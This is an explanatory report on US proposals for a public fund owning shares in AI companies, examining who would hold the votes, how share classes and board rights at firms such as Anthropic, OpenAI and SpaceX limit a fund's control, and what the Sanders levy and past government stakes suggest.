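# Who would control a public fund that owns shares in AI companies

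## The proposals for a public fund that owns AI company shares

A sovereign wealth fund is an investment fund that a state owns. Since 2025, politicians and AI companies in the United States have proposed a new kind that would hold shares in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta and pass some of the gains to the public. Most of the debate so far has been about the money. But shares can also carry votes, and somebody has to appoint the fund's managers, so the fund's design would also determine who gains influence over the companies that build the most capable AI systems.

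Governments run more than a hundred sovereign wealth funds, and most of the money in them comes from natural resources or foreign-exchange reserves. Norway and Alaska fund theirs with oil revenue. China has used part of its reserves, the dollars and other currencies that its central bank built up over years of trade surpluses. In both cases the state starts with cash, which the fund's managers can spread across many investments. Norway's fund owns small stakes in thousands of companies, all of them outside Norway. *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Senator Bernie Sanders's June 2026 essay in the New York Times, put the fund's value at more than $2 trillion. A fund like that would lose little from one bankruptcy, and Norway's government regulates almost none of the companies it partly owns.

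A fund of AI shares would start with shares that the companies gave it, either voluntarily or under a tax. The government that owned the fund would also regulate the companies. Because the fund would hold shares in only a few companies, all in one industry, a fall in AI share prices would affect all its holdings at once. Such a fall is a real possibility. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (August 28, 2026), an overview for members of Congress, cites the British railway mania of the 1840s and the dot-com boom. In both cases, investors poured money into technologies that did change the economy, but markets still fell sharply.

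A stake in AI companies may bring in no cash for years, whereas oil brings in money for as long as the wells run. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026, and Elon Musk's xAI lost $6.4 billion from operations in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion. Anthropic was a partial exception, on course in June for its first profitable quarter. Loss-making companies rarely pay dividends to their shareholders. A fund that had promised citizens a yearly payment would then have to sell shares to raise the money, and would lose any votes attached to them. Fortune likened a government stake in such companies to a bailout. The comparison fits if the government buys new shares, because the company then receives public money. It fits much less well if the companies give the shares away or surrender them as a tax.

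### Shares, votes and boards

A share is a unit of ownership in a company. Someone who owns 5% of the shares has a claim on 5% of whatever the company pays out to its owners. Shares usually also carry a separate right to vote at company meetings, mainly on who sits on the board of directors and on a few large events such as a merger. Shareholders do not ordinarily vote on product decisions, such as whether to release an AI model.

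The board of directors is the small group that hires and dismisses the chief executive and approves the company's biggest decisions. A shareholder who can elect most of the directors can, through them, replace the people who run the company.

Companies can also issue more than one class of shares, each with its own rights. At SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which also develops AI, Class B shares carry ten votes each, while the Class A shares it sells to the public carry one. The Council of Institutional Investors (2026), which speaks for pension funds and other large shareholders, objected in a letter to the company that Class B holders would also elect 51% of the directors for as long as a single Class B share remained. After the company listed on the stock exchange, Fortune (2026) reported that Musk's roughly 6.4 billion shares gave him about 82% of the votes. At the share price and market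 value in the same report, those shares make up only about 40% of the company's value. A headline about a "5% stake" is therefore incomplete without the voting rights, because 5% of a company's value can come with many votes or with none.

OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations. A public benefit corporation can earn profits for its shareholders, but its charter also names a public purpose, and its directors must weigh that purpose against the shareholders' returns. This legal form does not give the public a vote or a seat on the board.

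### From an executive order to a bill

The first step had little to do with AI. In February 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order, an instruction to federal agencies that needs no vote in Congress, giving the Treasury and Commerce secretaries 90 days to deliver a plan for a US sovereign wealth fund. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Orders Plan for a United States Sovereign Wealth Fund* (2025), they were to recommend how to pay for the fund, how it should invest and what structure it should have. The order left these difficult decisions to the plan.

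AI companies entered the discussion in October 2025, when Anthropic published *Preparing for AI's economic impact*, a list of nine policy ideas grouped by how badly AI might hurt the job market. The seventh, listed among the ideas for a scenario with dramatic job losses, was national sovereign wealth funds with stakes in AI. Anthropic wrote that government investment could spread the wealth from AI more evenly and could also "shape the sector's behavior". It did not explain how, though a shareholder's only options are voting, taking board seats, persuading the company privately or threatening to sell. Anthropic added that the list did not necessarily represent its own positions. Sanders left out that caveat in June 2026, when he counted Anthropic among the companies that had endorsed a fund.

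OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, went further and proposed a public wealth fund. The proposal was part of a document on policy for an economy with superintelligent AI, which OpenAI released on April 6, 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era*, 2026). According to the passage quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, the fund would give every citizen, "including those not invested in financial markets", a stake in the growth that AI brings. In that passage, OpenAI did not name a board for the fund or anyone to vote its shares.

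OpenAI may have left open who would run the fund because its proposals are at an early stage. The web page that accompanies its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" and invites others to refine them. By June 9 the company had received more than 400 responses, and it was offering research grants of up to $100,000 for work on these and related ideas. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had by then been pressing the idea of a fund on the Trump administration for about a year, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). That is enough time to form a view on who should run it.

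Trump took up the idea publicly on June 5, 2026, telling reporters on Air Force One that government stakes in AI companies would be "a partnership with the American public" and would make people rich. He didn't say how large the stakes would be. Axios reported that people in the industry had been discussing 1% to 5%. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* described the stakes Trump had in mind as voluntary and put the value of a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company at $60 billion.

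A holding of that size would pay each person little if it were shared across the whole population. If a fund paid out 5% of its value each year, a $60 billion holding would yield $3 billion, or about nine dollars for each American. Even a 5% stake in the same company would yield only about $22 per person. Stakes of this size would make people rich only if several companies joined and grew a great deal. Prospect notes that American workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024, so if AI displaced even a small fraction of that income, replacing it could soon cost more than such a fund earned.

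Sanders had asked for far more. On June 18 he introduced the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act (S. 4825), which would impose a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares, and place the shares in a fund under a seven-member commission. The commission would use its votes to block decisions that harm the public, and the fund would make direct payments to everyone in the country. His office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the payments would at first be more than $1,000 each. Trump said that he and Sanders were not that far apart on the economics. They were very far apart on control, because Sanders wants the public to be able to slow the companies down, while Trump was talking about a share of their success. The Congressional Research Service expects that if the bill became law, the companies or their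 shareholders might challenge it as unconstitutional.

Anthropic, meanwhile, was moving towards accounts in people's own names. Its *Economic Policy Framework* of June 2026 sorts its recommendations by unemployment rate (Anthropic, 2026). At about 5% unemployment, roughly a normal year, Anthropic wants the government to give people investment accounts, funded partly with equity in AI companies, that they can draw on for things like retraining or moving house. A sovereign wealth fund appears only in the last tier, for unemployment above any historical peak, among mechanisms Anthropic says it is "not yet ready to advocate".

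The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, does not mention a sovereign wealth fund in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the essay he published alongside the framework. He suggests that taxes on the relevant companies or a higher capital gains tax could pay for a universal basic income, and he names universal capital accounts as another route. He also worries that AI "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies", and wants checks on both. That view fits poorly with a government owning half of each company and holding half the votes. It also fits poorly with relying on a fund without votes as the check on the companies.

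### The 5% offer and the Trump Accounts

At the start of July, OpenAI was in early talks about giving the Trump administration a 5% stake, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* cites a person familiar with the matter who described the talks as very preliminary. It also reports that OpenAI wanted other AI developers to give up similar stakes, and American households to benefit through a vehicle not yet chosen.

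The proposal doesn't specify who would hold the shares, which matters more than the percentage. If the Treasury or the Commerce Department held them, there would be no fund, and officials who answer to the president would decide what to do with the shares. A fund with its own board might limit the president's control, depending on who could dismiss the board. If the shares went into millions of private accounts, no single public body would need to hold them. All three arrangements would fit the phrase "a 5% stake for the public". Investors who spoke to Axios were unimpressed by any version, and one who had invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic called the proposal a "political move" to win favor with the administration.

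One vehicle under discussion, Trump Accounts, already exists. The administration launched these investment accounts for American children on July 4, 2026, and many of them start with $1,000 of government money. In May, Huang and Roll (2026), two social policy scholars at Washington University in St. Louis, wrote about a New York Times report that White House and Treasury officials had discussed letting billionaires donate shares directly into the accounts. By the end of June, the administration had spoken with SpaceX about a donation, according to Semafor's *SpaceX, US government discuss stock donation for Trump Accounts* (2026). A week later, SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, announced a personal gift of one share, then worth $165, to each of more than 2 million children, as Hoffman (2026) describes in *SpaceX No. 2 exec donates $320 million of stock to Trump Accounts*.

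These are Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Together they make up roughly one in eight thousand SpaceX shares and a much smaller fraction of the votes. The gift to children is generous, but it transfers practically no control, and a gift a hundred times larger would still transfer very little.

The accounts' investment rules are also an obstacle to the idea. According to Fox Business' *'Trump accounts,' explained*, the accounts may hold only broad funds that track the whole US stock market, and families may not pick single companies or technology funds. A donated share in one AI company would seem to need an exception, or have to be sold and the proceeds put into an index fund. A child with an index fund already has a good deal of money in companies that work on AI. The Congressional Research Service calculates that a handful of large companies with major AI activities, including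 Nvidia, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, make up more than 40% of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. The firm that manages the index fund usually casts the votes on those shares.

### What the proposals leave open

Side by side, the proposals are much fuller on who should benefit than on who should decide.

| Proposal | Who would run it | Votes and company board seats | Payout to the public |
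|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's executive order, February 2025 | Left to a later plan | Left to a later plan | Left to a later plan |
| Anthropic's policy ideas, October 2025 | No detail | No detail, beyond a hope to "shape" the industry | Wider sharing of AI wealth, no method |
| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund, April 2026 | No detail | No detail | A stake for every citizen |
| Trump's remarks, June 2026 | No detail | No detail | A "partnership" with the public, no method |
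| Anthropic's capital accounts, June 2026 | No detail | No detail | Individual accounts, open to withdrawals for retraining and similar costs |
| Sanders's bill (S. 4825), June 2026 | A seven-member commission | Voting shares and seats on company boards | Direct payments to everyone |
| OpenAI's 5% talks, July 2026 | Undecided | No detail | Undecided; perhaps Trump Accounts |
| AI shares in Trump Accounts, 2026 | Accounts in each child's name | One vote a share in Shotwell's gift | Savings, out of reach until age 18 |

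Only Sanders's bill names a public body to run the fund and gives that body votes in the companies. This makes it the only proposal here whose account of control readers can test in detail, whether or not its answers are good. When a proposal leaves out votes, a company giving away shares has every reason to choose a class that leaves its own control intact, unless a law or contract requires voting shares.

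At the end of July, Fortune (2026) listed questions that the fund proposals had yet to answer, including who would choose the companies, how the government would earn income from the shares, and what would happen if share prices fell. On the last question, Sanders's office says that the companies would bear the losses and the federal government would not. This is partly right, because the Treasury would have paid nothing for the shares and so could not lose a purchase price. But the fund's value would fall with the share prices, and so would any payment that depended on it.

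Public funds that own shares in AI companies exist in other countries. The Congressional Research Service points to a British fund of £500 million, which began in 2026 and backs domestic AI start-ups to reduce the country's dependence on foreign AI. China's government has invested through venture capital funds for more than a decade, and often gets some decision-making rights with its shares. Both countries use these funds for industrial policy rather than to pay citizens from the profits of the largest AI developers.

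The United States had no such scheme either as of August 28, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. S. 4825 was still a bill, and as of July the White House had released no details of its own plans. The federal government owned shares in some technology companies, including 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel, but it had acquired them in separate deals through agencies such as the Commerce Department. It took the Intel stake under an existing law, the CHIPS Act, which subsidizes semiconductor production. Axios reported that the administration would probably need a new act of Congress to take stakes in the AI developers.

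## How much control a shareholding gives over an AI company

A 5% stake in an AI company could give a public fund a deciding vote or no influence at all. Most of the leading AI developers have separated ownership, which is a claim on the company's value, from control, which is the power to decide who runs it. Amazon and Google together own 28% of Anthropic, as Zinner reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), but neither can vote for its directors.

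### What shareholders can decide

Under the law of Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, shareholders not only elect directors and vote on mergers but also vote on selling nearly all of the company's assets and on changes to the charter, the document that sets out the share classes and their rights. The board normally has to act first, so shareholders can reject a merger that the directors have agreed to, but they can't arrange one without the board. They can also propose resolutions, such as one asking for a report on AI risks. These are usually only requests, and the directors can decline them even if a majority votes in favor.

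Directors and managers, not shareholders, decide on model releases and the safety tests that precede them. Anthropic says its board may weigh wider consequences against shareholders' returns when deciding, for example, whether to deploy a particular AI system. At OpenAI, a safety committee of the nonprofit foundation that controls the company can halt a release. A shareholder who wants to delay a model therefore has to persuade the directors or elect new ones. Directors are normally elected once a year, while the companies release new models every few months.

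Directors also control the product only indirectly. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), Anthropic's directors supervise the managers, and managers and staff decide how to train, price and release Claude, the company's AI model. Even the trust that elects most of Anthropic's directors has no authority over daily management or strategy.

Legal power over a company can also fail in practice. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on November 17, 2023. Four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, Altman was back and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving, as Stokel-Walker recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026). A fund with a majority on the board could likewise order a company to slow down, but it would still need the researchers to stay and the investors to keep paying for computing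 power.

### Who controls the companies now

Anthropic's arrangements are the most elaborate. The company announced a price of $83 a share on November 18, 2026 (Anthropic 2026), and listed on the stock exchange the next day. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before it first sells shares to the public, describes five classes of stock. Two of these classes have only one share each, and those two shares determine who controls the company. The Class T share belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in the company, and elects four of the seven directors. The Class F share belongs to a company owned by the seven co-founders and carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the other three directors. Neither share has any claim on profits.

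Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has gained power over time. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the original design, in which the trustees elected one of five directors at first and were to elect three later. The trustees now choose their own successors, so no outside shareholder can gain a majority of the board by buying stock.

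The public bought Class A shares, which together have the remaining 49.9% of the general vote. Anthropic warned buyers that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes two ways that could change. If no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote their special share, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share also disappears after 90 days with fewer than three founders at the company. Until one of these things happens, a public fund that bought every Class A share the founders do not own could still lose every contested vote.

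Amazon, Google and other business partners hold Class N shares, which have the same claim on profits as Class A but no general vote. Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund also holds them. According to Lichtenberg, it received 846.8 million, or roughly 5% of the company, worth about $70 billion at the offer price. OpenAI has discussed giving the public a stake of the same size. Class N shares generally turn into Class A shares when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, so a state fund that received new Class N shares from Anthropic would lack the general vote that a later buyer of those shares would usually get.

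The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls OpenAI. Nonprofit directors already controlled the business before its 2025 restructuring (Fortune, 2026). Since October 2025 the Foundation has had the right to appoint and remove every director of the company, although at the time of the restructuring it owned about 26% of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft. OpenAI took a first step towards a stock market listing with a confidential filing in June 2026, but at that point it had not decided on the timing (Wehner, 2026). A 5% stake in OpenAI would give a fund no say over the directors unless the Foundation gave up part of its right.

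Founders control three of the other companies through shares with extra votes. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg had about 61% of the votes at Meta with roughly 13% of the shares. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together had just over half of the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent. At SpaceX, which now includes xAI, Elon Musk has enough votes to elect every member of the board, according to SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Such structures are now common. Lichtenberg cites figures showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock.

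Microsoft and Nvidia each have one class of voting stock and no shareholder close to a majority. Their largest shareholders are asset managers with less than 10% each, so a fund with 5% would be one of the biggest voters in either company. Norway's sovereign wealth fund already votes stakes of less than 5% in both.

Investors can gain power over a company through contracts as well as votes. Zinner notes that some of Anthropic's suppliers, which own non-voting shares, also have contracts that govern when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it does not pay rent. In a crisis, those contracts may matter more than a few percent of the vote, although Zinner found no sign that suppliers had used them to pressure the company. A public fund could also bargain for contractual rights, or for a golden share, which lets a government veto specified decisions regardless of the size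 of its economic stake. The Trump administration obtained one when Nippon Steel took over U.S. Steel, according to the American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* A golden share that covered the release of dangerous models would give a government more power over safety than an ordinary 5% stake in any of these companies.

### When 5% of the votes matters

The Banzhaf index measures how often a shareholder's votes would change the result. It is named after John Banzhaf, an American lawyer who showed in the 1960s that some members of a New York county board had votes that could never change a result. A shareholder has a "swing" for each coalition of the other shareholders that would lose on its own but win if that shareholder joined. With *n* shareholders, the others can form 2^(*n*−1) coalitions, and the shareholder's score is the number of swings divided by that total.

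Suppose one holder has 61% of the votes, as Zuckerberg does at Meta, and a public fund has 5%. The 61% holder can win any majority vote without the fund, and all the other holders together, including the fund, have only 39%. The fund therefore has no swings, so its score is zero, and it would still be zero if the fund held the entire 39%.

The result changes when nobody has a majority. Take an invented company whose four shareholders hold 48%, 26%, 21% and 5% of the votes, and suppose that a proposal needs more than half to pass. The other three holders can form eight coalitions:

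| Others voting in favor | Their votes | Votes with the 5% holder | Does the 5% holder decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 5% | No |
| 48% holder | 48% | 53% | Yes |
| 26% holder | 26% | 31% | No |
| 21% holder | 21% | 26% | No |
| 48% and 26% holders | 74% | 79% | No |
| 48% and 21% holders | 69% | 74% | No |
| 26% and 21% holders | 47% | 52% | Yes |
| All three | 95% | 100% | No |

The 5%, 21% and 26% holders each swing two of the eight cases, because each can either give the largest holder enough votes to win or complete an alliance that outvotes it. The largest holder swings six. A 5% holding therefore gives as much voting power here as a 26% holding.

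If the 48% holder bought another 2.1% of the votes from anyone, it would have a majority and the 5% holder would again have no power. The index also treats every coalition as equally likely, but some shareholders are more likely to vote together than others. Early investors who chose a founder tend to vote with that founder, and a government fund might find few allies among investors who suspect it of wanting lower profits.

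A small stake would give a public fund little voting power at most of the leading AI developers. A 5% holder has no power over contested votes at Meta or SpaceX, or over the choice of directors at OpenAI. It also has none at Anthropic while the founders agree, or at Alphabet while Page and Brin vote together, though neither Page nor Brin has a majority alone. A 5% stake could tip a close vote at Microsoft or Nvidia, where votes are spread over a great many holders, but Nvidia is a chipmaker and Microsoft is better known for selling AI than for building the leading models.

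### How the Sanders levy would work

Bernie Sanders's U.S. Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, avoids the weakness of a small stake by requiring a company to pay a tax in newly issued shares until the government holds 50% of every class. The American Action Forum, a conservative think tank that opposes the bill, gives the example of a company with 100 shares. The company would have to issue 100 new shares to the government, for a total of 200, rather than hand over 50 existing ones.

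Existing shareholders keep all their shares, but each one's percentage of the company halves. A founder with 61 of the old 100 shares would have 61 of 200, or 30.5%. The other shareholders' combined stake would fall from 39% to 19.5%. Since the company receives no money for the new shares, each old share would be worth about half as much as before, even if investors had no concerns about the new co-owner. The company could not use its charter to refuse, because the bill overrides any limit on the number of shares and any rule that shareholders must approve new ones.

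Part of the tax, which Sanders calls one-time, would recur. Whenever the company issued more shares, including shares for employees, it would have to issue an equal number to the fund. If a company worth $1,000, half of it owned by the fund, raises $100 from new investors, it is then worth $1,100, and the fund's half has grown from $500 to $550. The new investors will insist on shares worth the $100 they paid. That leaves $450 for the earlier private shareholders, who had $500 before. In effect, the earlier shareholders pay the fund $50 for every $100 the company raises. Anthropic's November share sale brought in about $117 billion, according to Zinner, so if the tax had been in place, the sale would have moved more than $58 billion from existing shareholders to the fund. Companies would have a strong reason to borrow instead, and lenders would then gain some of the contractual power that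 new shareholders would otherwise have gained.

The fund's share could also rise above half. The American Action Forum describes it as fixed at 50%, but the bill's matching rule applies only when a company issues shares, not when it buys them back. If the company with 200 shares bought ten from private holders and cancelled them, the fund would own 100 of 190, or 52.6%. A penalty for underpaying the levy could raise the share further, because the bill calculates the additional charge using 60% instead of 50%. To give the fund 60%, a company with 100 old shares would have to create 150 new ones. Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity* mentions a $1 million charge, which the bill imposes for failing to file a return. A founder would probably worry more about an outright government majority.

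### What half of the votes would mean

A fund with exactly half the votes would fall just short of a majority. For mergers and charter changes, Delaware law generally requires a majority of all the votes that exist, including those nobody casts, so the fund could block any such proposal but could not pass one alone. In a company where the fund had 50%, the founder 30.5% and the remaining holders 19.5%, the fund would need only one other holder to agree. If the remaining holders vote as a bloc, the Banzhaf count, which is the number of winning combinations that would fail without a given holder, is three for the fund and one each for the founder and the bloc. The founder's 30.5% would therefore carry no more power than the bloc's 19.5%.

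Elections of directors usually count only the votes cast, and many small shareholders never vote. Suppose the fund and the founder both vote in full but only four-fifths of the remaining votes come in. The fund then has 50 of 96.1 votes, or 52%. Under the common rule that the candidates with the most votes win, it could fill every seat on the ballot instead of half of them. The bill would encourage this by directing the fund's managers to seek "the largest number the Fund's equity interests entitle it to elect". At a company such as Meta, half of the shares would therefore probably give the fund most of the board, unless the charter spread elections over several years or gave minority holders a protected share of the seats.

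The result could be quite different at Anthropic. The bill does not mention the company's special shares, so what happens to them is open to interpretation. But it defines an equity interest in a corporation simply as stock, and it requires half of every class. Read literally, the bill would require Anthropic to create a second Class T share and a second Class F share and give both to the fund.

| Anthropic's class | What it decides | Who holds it now | After the levy |
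|---|---|---|---|
| Class T | Four of seven directors | Long-Term Benefit Trust | One share each for the trust and the fund |
| Class F | 50.1% of the general vote | The founders' company | One share each for the founders and the fund |
| Class A | 49.9% of the general vote | Public investors, founders and others | Fund holds half |
| Class N | No general vote | Mainly business partners | Fund holds half |
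| Class E | A few limited matters | Employees other than the founders | Fund holds half |

In the general vote, the fund would have half of the founders' 50.1% and half of the public's 49.9%, which is again exactly half. Because some public investors would not vote, the fund could probably win the three general seats. For the four Class T seats, its only opponent would be the trust, which would have a single vote and presumably always cast it, so neither side could elect anyone without the other. Delaware directors normally stay in office until shareholders elect a successor, so the deadlock would favor the directors the trust had already chosen. The fund might end up well short of control, with three directors out of seven and a veto over replacements for the other four.

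Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as also allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If the fund held half of the founders' class of shares and half of the employees' class, they might no longer be able to do so without the fund's agreement. Whether the fund could itself overrule the trust this way would depend on how large a majority the charter required.

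The fund's power at OpenAI would depend on the legal form of the Foundation's right to appoint directors. If the right belongs to a class of stock that only the Foundation holds, the levy would produce the same two-sided deadlock, but over the whole board. If the right comes from a contract or a charter clause that names the Foundation, the fund could own half of all the shares and still have no power to appoint any directors. The levy would copy shares but not contracts, and the tax provisions would take effect 90 days after the bill became law. Founders of other companies might use that time to move powers out of the stock and into agreements that the bill does not clearly cover.

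A board's voting rules also affect how much control a fund would have. Before Anthropic's listing, its chief executive could break a tie among the directors, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). Under such a rule, a fund that won exactly half of the seats would lose every tied vote to the management it was supposed to restrain. If Congress wants the fund to control these companies, it would do better to guarantee the fund a number of board seats by law than to rely on half of the shares.

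### Splitting off the AI businesses

Many of the companies do other things besides AI, and Sanders's bill would force them to separate their AI business from the rest. The bill's levy would apply to any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centers, computing equipment for AI, advanced robotics or AI services. The bill defines AI services as developing, distributing or selling models that took at least 10^25 calculations to train, a threshold that officials would adjust over time. The levy would reach well beyond the best-known developers, to Nvidia for its chips, Microsoft for its data centers, and probably memory makers such as Micron.

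Each company would have 90 days to separate its AI business from its other businesses, and the Federal Trade Commission would enforce the deadline. The AI company could not run, lend to or own shares in any other kind of business. It also could not form a joint venture or share a director or senior manager with a company outside AI. The levy would then apply only to the separated AI company. For example, the government would own half of Alphabet's AI business but none of an advertising business that Alphabet had split off.

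For some companies, this would change control more than the levy would. SpaceX would have to separate its rocket business from its AI business, and Musk could not be an officer or director of both. Vas Narasimhan, whom the trust appointed to Anthropic's board in April 2026, is also chief executive of the drug company Novartis and would have to give up one of those posts.

The bill also forbids any entity in another line of business from "holding" an AI company, but doesn't define the word. If "holding" includes minority stakes, Amazon and Google would have to dispose of their 28% of Anthropic within the same 90 days. Their Class N shares would generally become voting shares when sold to unaffiliated buyers, so Anthropic would gain many new voting shareholders just as the fund became a shareholder. If "holding" means outright ownership, Amazon and Google could keep their shares.

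Ninety days is very short, since large companies usually take many months to divide their staff, contracts, debts and patents. The bill also handles delay badly. One clause imposes no tax until the separation is complete, but the next imposes it on the separated company no later than the deadline. A company that missed the deadline would have no separated AI business to tax, so it could argue that it owed nothing.

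### Whether the levy would survive in court

The Congressional Research Service expects a possible constitutional challenge but does not set out the grounds. The most obvious is the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property for public use without fair payment. Shareholders would argue that the levy takes half of their company without payment. The government would answer that a tax is not a taking, and American courts have generally agreed when the tax is paid in money. Here, however, the company would have to deliver its own stock. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government had to pay raisin growers for the part of their crop it required them to hand over. The government could reply that the growers gave up raisins that already existed, whereas the levy would take newly issued shares and leave the old ones with their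 owners. Shareholders would point out that each old share had lost half its value.

The other likely challenge concerns the type of tax. Under the Constitution, Congress must divide a "direct" tax among the states according to population, which would be unworkable for a levy on a handful of companies. Taxes on income are exempt from this rule, and so are excise taxes, which fall on an activity such as doing business. Sanders's bill calls its levy an excise on AI activity. But a company with $201 million in AI revenue would give up half of its stock, as would one with $100 billion, while one with $199 million would give up nothing. Since the amount taken doesn't grow with a company's AI business, challengers could argue that the levy is a tax on property, and therefore a direct tax. In *Moore v. United States* in 2024, the Supreme Court upheld a one-time tax on Americans who owned shares in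 certain foreign companies, but declined to rule on taxes on wealth.

The takings argument, if it succeeded, would cost the government more. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.4 trillion at its offer price, so paying for half of that company alone would cost about $700 billion. A voluntary gift of shares would avoid both disputes.

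## Who casts the fund's votes, and on whose behalf

Whether a public fund receives shares as a gift or as a tax, someone has to decide what to do with the votes attached to them. Governments' approaches have ranged from giving up the votes to casting all of them. The United States has tried several arrangements, mostly because it became a shareholder in banks, carmakers and an insurer during the 2008 financial crisis. Some of these arrangements give power to officials, but several leave it with the people who already run the company.

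### Shares without votes

A government can accept shares that carry no vote. For most of its bank investments after 2008, the US Treasury took preferred stock, which pays a set dividend before ordinary shareholders receive theirs and normally has no vote. At Bank of America, the government's shares could vote only in limited circumstances, and the government chose none of the 13 directors, according to *Financial Assistance* (2010), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

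This arrangement suits whoever already controls the company, because a founder can give away a tenth of the company's value without giving up any control.

The government still had influence at Bank of America. GAO found that the government had required changes to governance and executive pay at every company that received exceptional aid, and that 10 of the bank's 13 directors had joined since November 2008. But the government had this leverage because the bank needed its aid. A fund that received donated shares would have given the company nothing, so it would have no similar leverage.

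### Intel's promise from the government

In August 2025 the Commerce Department agreed to take 9.9% of Intel in ordinary voting shares. The contract, included in full in Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors, requires the department to vote for every nominee and proposal that Intel's board recommends and against all others. The department must also have its shares counted as present, which helps the board reach the minimum attendance for a valid meeting.

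The contract lets the department vote as it chooses when a proposal would have Intel break the agreement, would harm Intel's relationship with the federal government, or would make it harder for Intel to meet its obligations under the deal. The government can therefore use its votes to protect its own dealings with Intel, but it gave up an independent vote on who runs the company.

The government's promise to vote with Intel's board makes it harder for other shareholders to replace directors, although Intel's press release called the stake passive because it comes with no board seat or special right to information. If every share is voted, a challenger needs more than half of all votes and must find them among the 90.1% the government doesn't hold. That means winning 55.5% of the other shareholders' votes instead of 50%. If only three-quarters of the other shares are voted, the challenger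 needs about 57% of those votes. Intel warned investors that the promise would reduce their influence over the choice of directors. The D&O Diary's *Intel Derivative Suit Tests Governance Implications of Government Equity Stakes* (2026), an account of a shareholder's lawsuit over the deal, notes that government votes aligned with management could also affect decisions on executive pay and takeover defenses.

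Tierney (2025), a law professor, argues in *Intel and the New State Capitalism* that the public took on the risk of owning Intel but gave up the means to direct it. The deal also removed conditions attached to earlier subsidies, including the government's right to reclaim some of the money. Tierney's objection is strong if the purpose of the stake is to influence Intel. One advantage of the promise is that no president can use the shares to put allies on Intel's board.

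That protection has limits. Intel told investors that enforcing a contract against the government is "inherently uncertain", and the department may change the terms without Intel's consent if a new federal law requires it. A later Congress could therefore remove the contract's restrictions on how the department votes.

The government used a financial penalty instead of votes to influence the business decision it cared about most, which was whether Intel would keep its foundry business, which makes chips. It received warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, for another 240.5 million shares at $20 each. It can use them only if Intel stops owning at least 51% of the foundry business. As long as Intel's shares trade above $20, giving up the foundry would cost the other shareholders money. A fund could ask an AI company for something similar, such as warrants it could use only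 if the company dropped a safety commitment. The founders would keep all their votes but would lose money if the company dropped the commitment.

### Copying the other shareholders

A fund can also split its votes in the same proportions as the other shareholders. If they vote 60% for a proposal and 40% against, the fund splits its shares the same way, and the result is what it would have been without the fund. Unlike Intel's arrangement, this gives the board no extra support. It leaves the decision to the other shareholders, and at a company such as Meta the founder would decide.

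Treasury combined this method with its own judgment on a few core matters in 2010, when it was Citigroup's largest shareholder, with about 27%. *How Did Treasury Vote Its Citigroup Shares?* (Marron, 2010) quotes Treasury's rules for that year's shareholder meeting. Treasury would decide for itself how to vote on electing directors, changing the charter or bylaws, mergers, large asset sales and large issues of stock. On everything else it would copy the other shareholders' votes.

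At the meeting, Treasury voted for all 15 of the board's nominees, a plan to pay some employees in stock and a change in the number of shares. It followed the other shareholders' votes on executive pay and on six shareholder proposals, including some about political activity and corporate governance. Treasury said it would be "inappropriate to use its power as a shareholder" to advance public policy, which it thought Congress and regulators should decide through rules that apply to companies generally. A public fund that applied this principle would never vote on AI safety.

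Treasury also matched the other shareholders' votes on a plan to protect $46 billion in Citigroup's tax assets. Marron wondered what Treasury thought of the plan. It would gain as a shareholder if the bank paid less tax but lose as the tax collector, and matching the other votes let it avoid choosing between those interests.

A rule that lets a fund vote only on core matters restrains a small shareholder much more than a large one, because electing directors is a core matter. A shareholder that chooses most of the board doesn't need to vote on much else. GAO lists General Motors among the companies where the administration planned to be hands-off and vote only on core matters. But Treasury received 60.8% of the company, according to GAO (2009), and by mid-2010 the government had designated 10 of its 13 directors.

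Contracts can matter as much as the size of the stake. Treasury owned 9.85% of Chrysler, almost exactly the percentage it later took in Intel, yet the government designated three of Chrysler's nine directors and none of Intel's. Chrysler had needed a rescue, and the government was also its lender.

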